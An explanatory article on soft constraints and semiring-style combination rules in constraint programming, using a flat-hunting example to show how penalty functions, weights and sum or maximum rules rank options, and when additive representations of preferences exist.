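# Soft constraints and semirings: combining several preferences into one ranking

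## What is a soft constraint, and why use one?

A soft constraint is a condition that an option can meet to a greater or lesser degree. A hard constraint on rent divides flats into affordable and unaffordable ones, while a soft constraint ranks a flat 50 euros over budget above one 500 euros over. The idea comes from constraint programming, a field between artificial intelligence and operations research. In constraint programming, the user states the conditions of a problem, and a general-purpose program called a solver searches for an answer that meets them. Typical uses are timetabling, vehicle routing and product configuration.

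Most choices involve several soft constraints, so the separate grades must be combined into one judgement of each option. Adding the grades and using only the worst grade are two ways to do this, and they can rank the same options differently. A semiring is an algebraic structure, a set with two operations, that provides a common way to describe many such rules.

### Attributes, assignments and hard constraints

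An attribute is a feature of an option that can take several values, such as rent or commuting time (usually called a "variable" in the technical literature). Its domain is the set of those values. An assignment gives every attribute one value from its domain, and so describes one complete option. Each constraint concerns some of the attributes, called its scope, and a hard constraint lists the acceptable combinations of values for those attributes. *Possibilistic Constraint Satisfaction Problems or "How to handle soft constraints?"* (Schiex, 1992) likewise defines constraints as sets of partial assignments. A classical constraint satisfaction problem consists of a finite set of attributes, their domains and a set of hard constraints. A solution is an assignment that satisfies every constraint.

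Suppose that someone is looking for a flat and cares about rent, commute and noise. Three flats are on the market:

| Flat | Rent (euros) | Commute (minutes) | Noise (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,250 | 30 | 48 |
| B | 1,150 | 45 | 56 |
| C | 1,150 | 45 | 50 |

If the domains hold only the values in the table, there are two rents, two commutes and three noise levels, which makes twelve assignments. One of them (1,150 euros, 30 minutes, 48 dB) would suit the tenant better than any of the three flats, but no such flat is available. The market is therefore a first hard constraint. Its scope is all three attributes, and it allows only the three combinations that match available flats.

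The tenant now adds three limits, each with a single attribute in its scope: rent of at most 1,000 euros, a commute of at most 30 minutes, and noise of at most 50 dB. Flat A breaks the rent limit, flat C breaks the rent and commute limits, and flat B breaks all three. The classical problem therefore has no solution, and A is ruled out just as B is, even though A breaks only one limit.

### Two ways for hard constraints to fail

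Constraint programmers call a problem like this over-constrained. Here the limit on rent alone excludes every flat, but a problem can also be over-constrained when each condition is easy to meet by itself. Barták's *Modelling Soft Constraints* gives the example of a robot that has to get dressed from two pairs of shoes (sneakers and Cordovans), two shirts (red and white) and three pairs of trousers (blue, denim and grey). The sneakers go with the denim trousers but with neither shirt. The Cordovans go only with the grey trousers and the white shirt. The white shirt goes with the denim or blue trousers, and the red shirt only with the grey. The robot can match shoes with trousers, trousers with a shirt, or a shirt with shoes, but none of the twelve outfits satisfies all the rules.

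The obvious fix is to relax a constraint by hand. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2008), in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization*, remark that people rarely formalise this step and that it tends to be slow and difficult. A less obvious drawback is that whoever relaxes the limits also chooses the flat. If the tenant raises the rent limit to 1,250 euros, A passes and the other two still fail on commute. If the tenant instead raises the rent limit to 1,150 euros and the commute limit to 45 minutes, C passes and the other two fail. The classical problem gives no reason to prefer either change, because it contains no information about how much a broken limit matters.

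Relaxing the limits too much leaves too many solutions. With limits of 1,300 euros, 45 minutes and 60 dB, all three flats are solutions and count as equally good. A solver may return any of them, including B, even though C has the same rent and commute and is 6 dB quieter.

In the university timetabling problem that Rossi and colleagues describe, room sizes, opening hours and the rule that a teacher cannot be in two places at once are requirements. A teacher's wish to keep Fridays free and a policy of using small rooms where possible are preferences. If the planner makes every preference a hard constraint, there is often no timetable left. Leaving the preferences out allows many timetables but gives the planner no way to pick the one the teachers would like best. Schiex, Fargier and Verfaillie (1995) similarly observe in *Valued constraint satisfaction problems* that ignoring soft constraints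 gives solutions of poor average quality, and that making them hard may leave no solution at all.

### Degrees in place of verdicts

A soft constraint is a function that gives each combination of values in its scope a degree of violation or satisfaction. Lower is better on a violation scale, where zero usually means full satisfaction, and higher is better on a satisfaction scale, which often runs from 0 to 1. The two scales carry the same information, but papers differ in which they use, so it helps to check the direction before reading a formula. A hard constraint is the special case with only two degrees, full satisfaction and unacceptable violation, so one problem can contain both hard and soft constraints.

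Ranking the options then takes three steps. First, each constraint grades each option. Second, a combination rule merges the grades of an option into one value. Third, the values put the options in order. If *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ are the constraints, each giving a degree of violation, and ∗ stands for whatever combination rule is in force, the value of option *x* is

*V*(*x*) = *v*₁(*x*) ∗ *v*₂(*x*) ∗ … ∗ *v*ₘ(*x*),

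and *x* ranks above *y* when *V*(*x*) is lower than *V*(*y*). This remains a current way to set up such problems. *ASTOR* (2026), a paper on translating users' requirements into optimisation problems automatically, represents each preference by a violation function that is zero when the option satisfies the preference and grows as the violation grows, and keeps hard constraints alongside. It then considers two ways of merging the violations, a weighted sum and a strict order of priority tiers.

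A natural basis for grading the flats is how far each one exceeds the tenant's original limits. A is 250 euros over and within the other two limits. B is 150 euros, 15 minutes and 6 dB over. C is 150 euros and 15 minutes over. These amounts are in three different units, so grading functions must convert them to degrees on a common scale before they can be combined. Even without a common scale, ranking B above C would be hard to defend, because C does as well as B on two constraints and better on the third. A has one large overshoot and C has two others, so which of them comes first depends on the grading functions and the combination rule.

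Several early formalisms attach a single number to a whole constraint instead of grading every combination of values. With Schiex's possibilistic constraints, a user can state that delivery before the 21st is necessary to degree 0.7, and an assignment either meets that date or misses it. Schiex notes that the formalism does not aim to express a wish such as "not too late after the 21st", where a one-day delay should be less bad than a ten-day delay. If the rent limit had a single number attached, a rent of 1,001 euros would be exactly as bad as one of 1,250. A function that grades each combination of values can express both kinds of constraint, since it can give every forbidden combination the same degree.

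### From line drawings to a general framework

Bistarelli and Rossi, in *Semiring-based soft constraints*, trace constraint programming to a few papers from the 1970s, including one by Ugo Montanari in 1974. Computer vision researchers began using degrees almost at once. In *Scene Labeling by Relaxation Operations*, Rosenfeld, Hummel and Zucker (1976) wanted to interpret line drawings of solid objects. Each line can be a convex edge, a concave edge, or the outline of a surface that hides what is behind it on one side or the other. That makes four labels per line and 64 combinations for a plain triangle, of which only eight are consistent. In an ideal drawing, a label is either possible or impossible, but the shading in a photograph provides weaker evidence. For example, under some lighting a convex edge has a slight highlight and a concave one a slight shadow. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore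 gave each label a weight between 0 and 1. Their procedure starts every label at weight 1 and lowers the weights step by step until they are compatible with each other.

They called this the fuzzy model, after fuzzy sets, in which an element can be a partial member. They thought it less satisfactory than the probabilistic models in the same paper because its weights could fall but never rise. The weights measured how well the interpretations of neighbouring lines fitted together, not anyone's preferences.

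Constraint hierarchies introduced preferences in the everyday sense. Borning and colleagues (1989), in *Constraint Hierarchies and Logic Programming*, observed that most constraint systems let a programmer state only what must hold, while interactive graphics, page layout and decision support also need preferences. In a constraint hierarchy, the user labels each constraint as required or as preferred at some strength, and satisfying a stronger constraint takes precedence over satisfying any number of weaker ones. Barták applies this to the robot, with a required match between shirt and trousers, a strong preference for matching shoes and trousers, and a weak preference for matching shirt and shoes. The best outfits are then the white shirt with denim trousers and sneakers, and the red shirt with grey trousers and Cordovans. Both break only the weak constraint. If the strong and weak constraints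 swap strengths, the best outfits are the white shirt and Cordovans with either denim or blue trousers.

*Partial constraint satisfaction* (Freuder, 1989) keeps the usual notion of a solution and changes the problem instead. Given the original problem, a space of alternative problems and a metric that measures the distance between problems, one looks for a solvable problem as close as possible to the original. For the robot, it is enough to allow one extra pair, the white shirt with the sneakers. If the metric counts added pairs, that repair is at distance one. The metric makes the tenant's improvised relaxation of limits measurable, but the result now depends on the choice of metric, as it previously depended on the choice of limit.

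A simple version is to find the assignment that satisfies the most constraints. *Partial constraint satisfaction*, by Freuder and Wallace, later reported extensive experiments on this case. Of the tenant's three original limits, A satisfies two, C one and B none, so the order is A, C, B. This gives a ranking, which the classical problem did not, but it is crude because an overshoot of one euro counts the same as an overshoot of 250.

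By the early 1990s there were many such proposals. In fuzzy constraints, the quality of an option was its lowest degree of satisfaction. Lexicographic constraints broke the ties that this left. Probabilistic constraints dealt with conditions that might not apply, and multiplied probabilities. Weighted constraints used sums. Rossi and colleagues sort these proposals by motive, roughly along the lines of the two failures of the classical problem. Researchers devised the fuzzy, lexicographic and probabilistic versions to describe real situations more faithfully than a yes or no allows, and the weighted version mainly to find some answer to over-constrained problems.

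Each proposal came with its own theory, algorithms and code. *Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited*, a retrospective by four researchers who built the general frameworks (Bistarelli, Fargier, Rossi and Schiex), describes the early formalisms as "largely disconnected". Much of the work was duplicated. A standard way to find the best option is branch and bound, which fills in the attributes one at a time and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it can no longer beat the best complete one found so far. Researchers had written separate versions of this for priorities, fuzzy degrees and costs. Schiex, Fargier and Verfaillie wrote a single version that left the combination rule open, and recovered the published algorithms of four earlier works as special cases.

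A general treatment also lets us explain why a technique works for one formalism but fails for another by pointing to a property of the combination rule. Anyone who invents a new rule can then check for that property instead of starting again.

Two groups independently developed such a treatment and presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal in August 1995. Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1995) used semirings in *Constraint Solving over Semirings*, while Schiex, Fargier and Verfaillie used a simpler structure with a single operation. Both groups left the combination rule unspecified and studied what follows from the few properties that all reasonable rules share.

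Unification did not quickly persuade practitioners to use soft constraints. Barták surveyed the field after both frameworks had appeared and concluded that mainstream users probably did not use soft constraints, mainly because the solving algorithms were too slow. Unification also did not reach every neighbouring field. The 1995 authors admit in their retrospective that they and others overlooked closely related results from Kiev, published in Russian in 1976, for decades. They blame this partly on different communities using different names for the same operation.

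*Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs* (Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues, 1999) shows how to translate problems between the two frameworks, provided that any two degrees are comparable, meaning that one is better or they are equal. The semiring framework also allows degrees that are not comparable, as when one option is cheaper, another is quieter, and nobody has said how to weigh price against noise.

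## How does an attribute value become a degree of violation?

Whoever writes a grading function for the flats must choose how fast the degree grows with the excess over the limit and how large one degree is. Either choice can change which flat ranks first, even if the combination rule stays the same.

### Fixed, linear and quadratic penalties

Let *x* be the value of an attribute, *L* its limit and *w* a positive weight. The excess is *e* = max(0, *x* − *L*), which is zero for any value within the limit. Three common penalties are:

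- fixed: *v*(*x*) = 0 if *e* = 0, and *w* otherwise
- linear: *v*(*x*) = *w* · *e*
- quadratic: *v*(*x*) = *w* · *e*²

A fixed penalty fits cases where only crossing the limit matters. For example, a parcel over 2 kg moves into the next postage band whether it weighs 2.1 or 2.9 kg. Under a linear penalty, every euro over the limit adds the same amount, whereas under a quadratic penalty each further euro adds more than the last. If the excess is counted in steps of 50 euros and *w* is 1, the quadratic penalty rises by 1 for the first step, 3 for the second and 5 for the third. A quadratic penalty might suit a tenant whose savings can absorb a small overshoot but not a large one.

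Suppose that the tenant chooses linear penalties, with one degree for every 50 euros above 1,000, every 5 minutes above 30 and every 2 dB above 50:

*v*(rent) = max(0, rent − 1,000) / 50
*v*(commute) = max(0, commute − 30) / 5
*v*(noise) = max(0, noise − 50) / 2

Flat A's rent is 250 euros too high, which gives a degree of violation of 5 for rent and 0 for commute and noise. The table shows the degrees of all three flats in the order rent, commute, noise. For comparison, it also shows a fixed penalty of 1 and the squares of the linear degrees.

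| Flat | Fixed | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (25, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 3) | (9, 9, 9) |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | (9, 9, 0) |

By choosing these step sizes, the tenant treats 50 euros of rent, 5 minutes of travel and 2 dB of noise as equally bad. A richer tenant might count one degree per 100 euros, which would give A's rent a degree of 2.5 instead of 5. The unit of the attribute also matters. Decibels are logarithmic, with every increase of 10 dB multiplying sound power by ten, so a penalty that is linear in decibels is far from linear in sound power.

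These formulas can give fractions, as with a rent of 1,020 euros, but much of the software for weighted problems uses whole numbers. Sewa, Allouche and colleagues (2026) note in *Assignment Problems in Cost Function Networks* that costs can be rational but integers make exact computation simpler. The tenant can avoid most fractions by multiplying all degrees by 50, which gives 1 per euro, 10 per minute and 25 per decibel and keeps the exchange rates the same.

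Some attributes have a target instead of a limit, so the penalty should grow as the value moves away from the target in either direction. *A Maximal Tractable Class of Soft Constraints* (Cohen, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) uses the squared distance (*x* − *t*)² from a target *t*. For two attributes that should be close to each other, it uses |*x* − *y*|ʳ for some *r* of at least 1. The penalty is linear in the gap when *r* = 1, and a larger *r* penalizes wide gaps disproportionately.

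### Values that are out of the question

The tenant may be willing to discuss 1,150 euros but be unable to pay more than 1,500. A top degree, written ⊤ and often equal to infinity, covers this case:

*v*(rent) = 0 if rent ≤ 1,000
*v*(rent) = (rent − 1,000) / 50 if 1,000 < rent ≤ 1,500
*v*(rent) = ⊤ if rent > 1,500

A single ⊤ makes the whole option unacceptable under both the sum rule and the maximum rule, because adding anything to infinity gives infinity and no degree is larger. *Virtual Arc Consistency for Linear Constraints in Cost Function Networks* (Montalbano, de Givry and Katsirelos, 2025) uses "hard" only for functions with no values other than 0 and ⊤. Under that definition, the rent function above is soft, although it forbids some rents outright. Cohen and colleagues point out that if every ⊤ in a set of hard constraints becomes a 1, the sum counts the broken constraints.

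Under the sum rule, a large finite penalty can have nearly the same effect as an infinite one if it exceeds the sum of all the other penalties. If 20 other constraints have penalties of at most 1 each, a penalty of 21 is enough. Cohen and colleagues use this technique in one of their proofs. When no option meets the condition, an infinite penalty makes all options tie as unacceptable, while a finite one still lets the solver find the least bad option.

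### Fuzzy membership functions

Schiendorfer, Knapp and colleagues (2018), in *MiniBrass*, a paper on a modelling language for soft constraints, describe a fuzzy constraint by a membership function, which gives each assignment a degree of satisfaction from 0 to 1. For an attribute where less is better, a typical function has a fully satisfactory zone up to *a* and a sloping edge from *a* to *b*:

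*μ*(*x*) = 1 if *x* ≤ *a*
*μ*(*x*) = (*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*) if *a* < *x* < *b*
*μ*(*x*) = 0 if *x* ≥ *b*

With *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 1,500 euros, A's rent gets 0.5 and the rent of B and C gets 0.7. If the edges for commute and noise end at 80 minutes and 70 dB, flats A, B and C get (0.5, 1, 1), (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.7, 1). Each of these numbers is 1 minus a tenth of the linear degree of violation, so along the slope the function falls at a constant rate as the linear penalty rises.

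Beyond the end of the slope, a linear penalty keeps growing, while the membership function stays at 0, which in fuzzy constraint problems means that the combination is not allowed. The choice of *b* therefore sets both the cut-off and the steepness of the slope. If the tenant moves *b* to 2,000 euros just to keep some expensive flats under consideration, the membership degree of A's rent also rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A function with more than one sloping piece avoids this side effect.

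### Tables for combinations of values

Each function so far, apart from the one for the gap between two attributes, grades one attribute at a time. That fails when the effect of one attribute depends on another. Imagine a tenant who minds street noise more when a long commute means getting up early:

| Commute | 48 dB | 50 dB | 56 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 45 minutes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

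This table cannot be produced by adding separate penalties for commute and noise. At 48 dB the commute makes no difference, so the commute penalty would have to be the same for 30 and 45 minutes, and then the last column could not contain both 2 and 5. A single constraint with both attributes in its scope can represent the table, because the modeller can choose the value of each cell freely.

The drawback of tables is their size. The table above has six cells, but a table over ten attributes with ten values each would have ten billion. As Montalbano and colleagues note, the memory for a table grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so tables are practical only for small scopes. For larger scopes, a formula or logical expression has to define the function.

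### Priorities for whole constraints

Each of Schiex's possibilistic constraints has a single numerical priority. If all degrees are comparable, the translation by Bistarelli and colleagues converts such priorities into degrees for each combination of values, or converts those degrees back into priorities, without changing any option's combined value.

Priorities are easy to convert to degrees, since every combination the constraint allows gets the best degree and every combination it forbids gets the constraint's priority. A limit of 1,000 euros with priority 4 becomes a function that is 0 up to 1,000 and 4 above, which is the fixed penalty again. Constraints that may not apply are converted similarly. If a constraint has probability *p* of applying, allowed combinations get 1 and forbidden ones get 1 − *p*, the probability that they are acceptable.

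In the other direction, one graded constraint becomes several constraints with the same scope, one for each degree that occurs in it. Each new constraint has its degree as its priority and forbids exactly the combinations that had that degree. The rents on the market are 1,150 euros, with degree 3, and 1,250 euros, with degree 5. The translation produces one constraint with priority 3 that forbids only 1,150, and another with priority 5 that forbids only 1,250. Every rent breaks exactly one of the two constraints, so the result is right under any combination rule, even though the first constraint accepts the higher rent.

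A person would more likely write nested limits, such as "at most 1,100" and "at most 1,200". These also work, but their priorities then depend on the combination rule. A rent of 1,250 breaks both limits. To give it a degree of 5, the priorities must be 3 and 5 under the maximum rule, which counts only the larger one, or 3 and 2 under the sum rule, which adds them. A modeller who switches from the maximum rule to the sum rule without changing the priorities would give the same rent a degree of 8.

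### Conditions over many attributes

A condition such as "these courses must all take place at different times" has no obvious excess to measure. Constraint programmers call it the "all different" constraint. As a hard constraint it is simple, and Sewa and colleagues write it as a function that is 0 if all values differ and ⊤ otherwise. For the soft version somebody has to decide what counts as a small violation. Hebrard, Marx and colleagues (2011) credit two measures to Petit, Régin and Bessière (2001), in *Specific Filtering Algorithms for Over-Constrained Problems*. One is the smallest number of attributes that would have to change their value, and the other is the number of pairs that clash. If value *d* occurs *n*(*d*) times, the measures are

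attributes to change = sum over all values *d* that occur of (*n*(*d*) − 1)
clashing pairs = sum over all values *d* that occur of *n*(*d*) · (*n*(*d*) − 1) / 2

Suppose four courses have the time slots 1, 1, 1, 2. Two of the first three courses must move, so the first measure is 2. Those three courses form three pairs that share a slot, so the second measure is 3. With the slots 1, 1, 2, 2, both measures are 2. The two timetables are therefore equally bad if we count changes, but the first is worse if we count pairs. If *n* courses all share one slot, the first measure is *n* − 1 and the second is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so choosing between them is like choosing between a linear and a quadratic penalty.

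The better measure depends on what happens when attributes share a value. A student with three courses at the same time can attend one and misses two, so the number of changes is also the number of courses missed. If the attributes are the frequencies of radio transmitters, every pair on the same frequency interferes, so the number of such pairs is the more natural count. The formula for changes also assumes enough free values to move to. With only two time slots, no number of moves would separate all four courses.

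*On global warming* (Van Hoeve, Pesant and Rousseau, 2006) gives a general method for measuring violations of this kind. It represents the constraint as a network, adds extra connections that carry penalties, and takes the smallest total penalty of a flow through the network as the degree of violation. For "all different", each attribute sends one unit of flow to its value, and each value can pass on one unit without penalty. To count changes, every further unit adds a penalty of 1, so three courses in one slot give 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. To count pairs, the second unit adds 1 and the third adds 2, because the third course clashes with both courses already there, so the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

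The method also covers the global cardinality constraint, which limits how often each value may occur. Suppose a rota for five nurses needs three or four people on days and one or two on nights. If all five are on nights, the day shift is three short and the night shift has three too many. The degree of violation is 6 if we add the shortage and the surplus, or 3 if we count the nurses who must change shifts to repair the rota.

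### A scoring scheme for school timetables

Researchers in school timetabling have agreed on a common way to score violations. Post, Ahmadi and colleagues (2010) compared how schools in Australia, England, Finland, Greece and the Netherlands build their timetables, then introduced a file format, now called XHSTT, in *An XML format for benchmarks in High School Timetabling*. Krystallidis and Ruiz-Torrubiano (2024), in *Introducing Individuality into Students' High School Timetables*, call it the most widely used format for the problem.

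Every constraint in XHSTT has a weight, a cost function and a field that marks it as required or not. The constraint first yields a deviation, such as the number of idle periods (gaps between two lessons on the same day) above a maximum. The cost function may then square the deviation, and the weight multiplies the result. In an example from Post and colleagues, a soft constraint with weight 10 and a quadratic cost function allows each student at most three idle periods a week. A student with 1, 0, 2, 3 and 1 idle periods from Monday to Friday has seven in total, so the deviation is 4 and the cost is 10 · 4² = 160.

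A linear cost function would give the same student a cost of 40. Two students who are each two periods over the limit would also have a total cost of 40 under the linear function, but 80 under the quadratic one. The quadratic function therefore favours timetables that spread the idle periods over several students.

Required constraints in XHSTT have weights, like the others, instead of a top degree. According to the tutorial for the University of Twente's *XHSTT*, their costs go into a total called the infeasibility value, while the costs of soft constraints go into the objective value. A solver tries to minimise the infeasibility value first and the objective value second. Post and colleagues see this as an advantage because, if some lessons cannot be scheduled, the school can still say which ones it would rather lose. A function with ⊤ would treat all such timetables as equally unacceptable.

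The format can also express an order of preference through nested constraints. Krystallidis and Ruiz-Torrubiano describe a student who wants to learn Spanish, would accept Italian next, and French last. The required constraint is that the student takes exactly one of the three. One soft constraint is that the student takes exactly one of Spanish and Italian, and the other is that the student takes Spanish. Spanish breaks neither soft constraint, Italian breaks only the second, and French breaks both. If the weights are 4 for the first and 1 for the second, the penalties are 0, 1 and 5, which would suit a student who hardly minds Italian but dislikes French. Other weights keep the same order with different gaps.

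### What the numbers have to mean

The maximum rule compares degrees but never adds them, so it needs only a common order. The tenant must be able to say whether 150 euros too much is worse than 15 minutes too long, but need not say by how much. Bistarelli and colleagues note that any totally ordered set works, whether its elements are numbers or symbols, so the tenant could grade with the words "fine", "annoying", "serious" and "unacceptable". Squaring every degree doesn't change the order of the worst degrees, since 5, 3 and 3 for A, B and C become 25, 9 and 9.

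However, all the constraints must share the same order. If the tenant changes only the rent scale, to one degree per 100 euros, A's worst degree drops to 2.5 while B's and C's stay at 3, so A moves from last place to first.

The sum rule also requires the differences between degrees to be comparable. The linear degrees of A add up to 5 and those of C to 6, so A ranks ahead of C. This implies that an extra 15 minutes of commuting is worse than an extra 100 euros of rent. After squaring, the sums are 25 and 18, and C ranks ahead of A. Squaring preserves the order of the individual degrees, so somebody who knows only that order has no basis for choosing between the two results. Multiplying all degrees by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, and neither does adding a constant to one constraint's degrees for every option.

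People often know the order of their priorities but not how much each one matters. In an example from Schiendorfer and colleagues, a hospital may be sure that having two nurses on the night shift matters more than giving nurse Jones the day off. They consider inventing numbers for such a preference a demanding task. Bistarelli and colleagues construct weights from the order alone. Constraints of the lowest priority get weight 1. The weight for each higher level is the weight of the level below, multiplied by one more than the number of constraints at that lower level. With four weak constraints, two medium ones and one strong one, the weights are 1, 5 and 15. Breaking all the weak constraints costs 4, which is less than breaking one medium constraint, and breaking all the weak and medium ones costs 14, which is less than breaking the strong one. These weights are suitable only if no number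 of weaker violations should ever outweigh a stronger one. A hospital that would leave the night shift one nurse short to avoid a dozen smaller problems needs different weights, which cannot be derived from the order alone.

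## What ranking do we get by adding up the violations?

The linear degrees of flat A add up to 5, those of C to 6 and those of B to 9. The sum rule therefore ranks A first and B last. Constraint programmers call a problem with this rule a weighted constraint problem. Its degrees run from 0 to ∞, they are combined by addition, and a solver looks for an assignment with the lowest total. Schiex and colleagues trace the practice of adding costs in constraint problems to Shapiro and Haralick in 1981.

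If every constraint has a fixed penalty of 1, the sum is the number of broken constraints. Freuder and Wallace studied this special case, called MAX-CSP, which ranks the flats A, C, B. Unequal fixed penalties would give the same order, since A breaks only the rent limit, C breaks the rent and commute limits, and B breaks all three. An option that satisfies every constraint another satisfies, and at least one more, always ranks higher unless its value is already infinite. Bistarelli and colleagues call this property strict monotonicity. When penalties depend on the size of each violation, an option that breaks fewer constraints can rank lower, because one large overshoot can add more to the sum than two small ones.

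### Weights as exchange rates

A weight multiplies all the degrees of one constraint. So far each weight has been 1. If the tenant raises the weight of rent and leaves the other two alone, the order changes twice:

| Weight of rent | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 9 | C, A, B |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | 15 | C, B, A |

A costs 100 euros more than C and saves 15 minutes of travel. With a weight of 1, 50 euros count as much as 5 minutes, so a minute is worth 10 euros and A's shorter commute is worth 150 euros. With a weight of 2, a minute is worth 5 euros, so the shorter commute is worth 75 euros, which is less than the extra rent. The two flats tie at a weight of 1.5, where a minute is worth about 6.67 euros. The weights are thus exchange rates between attributes, and the tenant can check them by asking whether the trades they imply are acceptable.

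With linear degrees, the rate of exchange between rent and commute is constant only above the limits. A commute of 20 minutes has the same degree as one of 30, so the ten minutes saved can't make up for any rent over the limit. With quadratic degrees, the rate varies above the limits too. For a flat that is four steps over on rent and two steps over on commute, reducing the rent by a small fraction of a step is worth twice as much as reducing the commute by the same fraction.

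People often read weights as statements of importance instead. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this a "common but critical mistake" in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measuring preferences over several attributes. "Rent is twice as important as commuting" leaves unclear whether we are comparing a euro with a minute or 100 euros with an hour. The weight on rent becomes a hundred times larger if we measure rent in hundreds of euros rather than euros, although the tenant's preferences are the same.

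The choice of weights matters just as much when organisations rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) compares several ways of weighting the eight indicators in an index of technological achievement. Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries with equal weights, but second when evaluators set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs, because those weights put almost half of the total on technology exports and university education. The same change moves the Netherlands from sixth to eleventh. The OECD states that such weights measure willingness to trade one indicator for another, not the importance of each. Yet evaluators using the pairwise method judge which of two indicators is more important, and by how much, so the method seems to encourage people to misread the weights as measures of importance.

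A better question is what change in one attribute would exactly make up for a change in another. In an example that Bouyssou and Pirlot take from the decision analysis literature, a consultant has to choose between two offices with the same commute. The first has 700 square feet, basic services and 80% of the clients nearby, for 1,700 dollars a month. The second has 950 square feet, full services and 85% of the clients nearby, for 1,900 dollars. The consultant would pay 250 dollars a month for the extra space and 100 dollars for the better services. The first office is therefore as good as one with 950 square feet at 1,950 dollars, and the second is as good as one with basic services at 1,800 dollars. These adjusted offices have the same size and services, but the second is cheaper and has more clients nearby, so the consultant can conclude that it is better without saying which attribute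 is most important.

### When does a sum fit someone's preferences?

Suppose a tenant can rank every combination of rent, commute and noise. A sum fits this ranking if we can find a function for each attribute such that adding the functions' values gives the same order. Decision theorists call such a sum an additive representation of the ranking.

The main requirement is mutual preferential independence. If two options have the same values on some attributes, those shared values must not affect which option is better. If two flats are equally noisy, for instance, the tenant's preference between their combinations of rent and commute must not depend on how noisy they are. A sum always meets this condition because the shared terms cancel. The condition must hold for every group of attributes, so it isn't enough that the tenant always prefers a lower rent, a shorter commute and less noise.

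In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu showed, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, how far independence goes towards guaranteeing a sum. As Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, summarises the result, independence is most of what we need with three or more attributes that matter, while two attributes require an additional condition. Debreu relied on continuity. Krantz and colleagues gave an algebraic version in 1971, and its conditions for three or more attributes, as Bouyssou and Pirlot present them, are:

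- The ranking is complete and transitive, so any two options are comparable and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- The ranking satisfies independence.
- At least three attributes are essential, meaning that a change in each of them sometimes makes a difference.
- Restricted solvability holds. If one rent makes a flat better than some rival and another rent makes it worse, a rent in between makes the two exactly equal.
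- The Archimedean condition holds. Equal steps along an attribute, however small, eventually pass any value that is available.

The proof constructs the degrees by using a step on one attribute to measure another. For example, a rent increase from 1,000 to 1,050 euros can measure commute. The tenant names the commute at 1,000 euros that would be exactly as bad as a 30-minute commute at 1,050 euros. If the answer is 35 minutes, that commute gets degree 1. The tenant then names the commute at 1,000 euros that would be as bad as a 35-minute commute at 1,050 euros, and this one gets degree 2. An answer of 40 minutes would fit a linear penalty so far, while 38 minutes would mean the penalty is getting steeper. Repeating the question gives a scale for commute, and a step on that scale can then measure rent.

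With only two attributes, these answers could still contradict each other. If one step over on rent is as bad as one step over on commute, and two steps over on rent are as bad as two on commute, then in a sum, a flat that is two steps over on rent and one on commute must be as bad as a flat that is one step over on rent and two on commute. Independence alone doesn't guarantee this. The extra requirement is called the Thomsen condition, and it follows from the other conditions when there are three essential attributes.

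Rescaling all the resulting degrees together or adding a constant to each function preserves the ranking, but any other change alters it somewhere. Linear and squared degrees therefore can't both describe the same tenant once enough combinations are available.

Constraint problems usually have finite domains, and there the theorem often doesn't apply. Gonzales points out that the standard theories require solvability on every attribute, which rules out discrete ones. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a finite ranking that satisfies independence but fits no sum. Here it is with rents and commutes in place of their letters, and 1 as the best rank:

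| Rent | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,100 euros | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1,200 euros | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranking looks reasonable because lower rents and shorter commutes are always better. Let *r* and *c* be the degrees of violation for rent and commute. Rank 7 is ahead of rank 8, so *r*(1,200) + *c*(40) < *r*(1,100) + *c*(50). Rank 2 is ahead of rank 3, so *r*(1,100) + *c*(30) < *r*(1,000) + *c*(40). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives *r*(1,200) + *c*(30) < *r*(1,000) + *c*(50), which would put rank 6 ahead of rank 4.

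No finite list of conditions like independence detects every such conflict in finite problems of all sizes. But a given set of comparisons is easy to test. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown degrees, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine whether the inequalities have a common solution. Ranking only the three flats on the market cannot reveal a conflict if C is ahead of B, because each such order fits some sum.

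Multiplying doesn't avoid these conditions, because a product of positive numbers ranks options exactly as the sum of their logarithms does. Bistarelli and colleagues use this to turn probabilistic constraints into weighted ones, by giving a constraint that applies with probability *p* the weight −log(1 − *p*). If two constraints each have an even chance of applying, each has a weight of about 0.69. An option that breaks both has a total of about 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 1/4 that the option is acceptable.

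### When the exchange rate depends on a third attribute

Separate penalties for commute and noise could not produce the degrees of the tenant who minds street noise more when a long commute means getting up early. That leaves open whether some other numbers would give the same ranking. Adding the linear degrees for rent settles it. In each sum below, the first number is the degree for rent and the second is the degree for commute and noise together:

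| Noise | 1,250 euros, 30 minutes | 1,150 euros, 45 minutes | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 dB | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | cheaper flat |
| 56 dB | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 | shorter commute |

This tenant will pay 100 euros to save 15 minutes on the loud street but not on the quiet one. With a separate function for each attribute, the noise term would cancel in both rows, and *r*(1,150) + *c*(45) would have to be both smaller and larger than *r*(1,250) + *c*(30), which is impossible for any choice of functions or weights.

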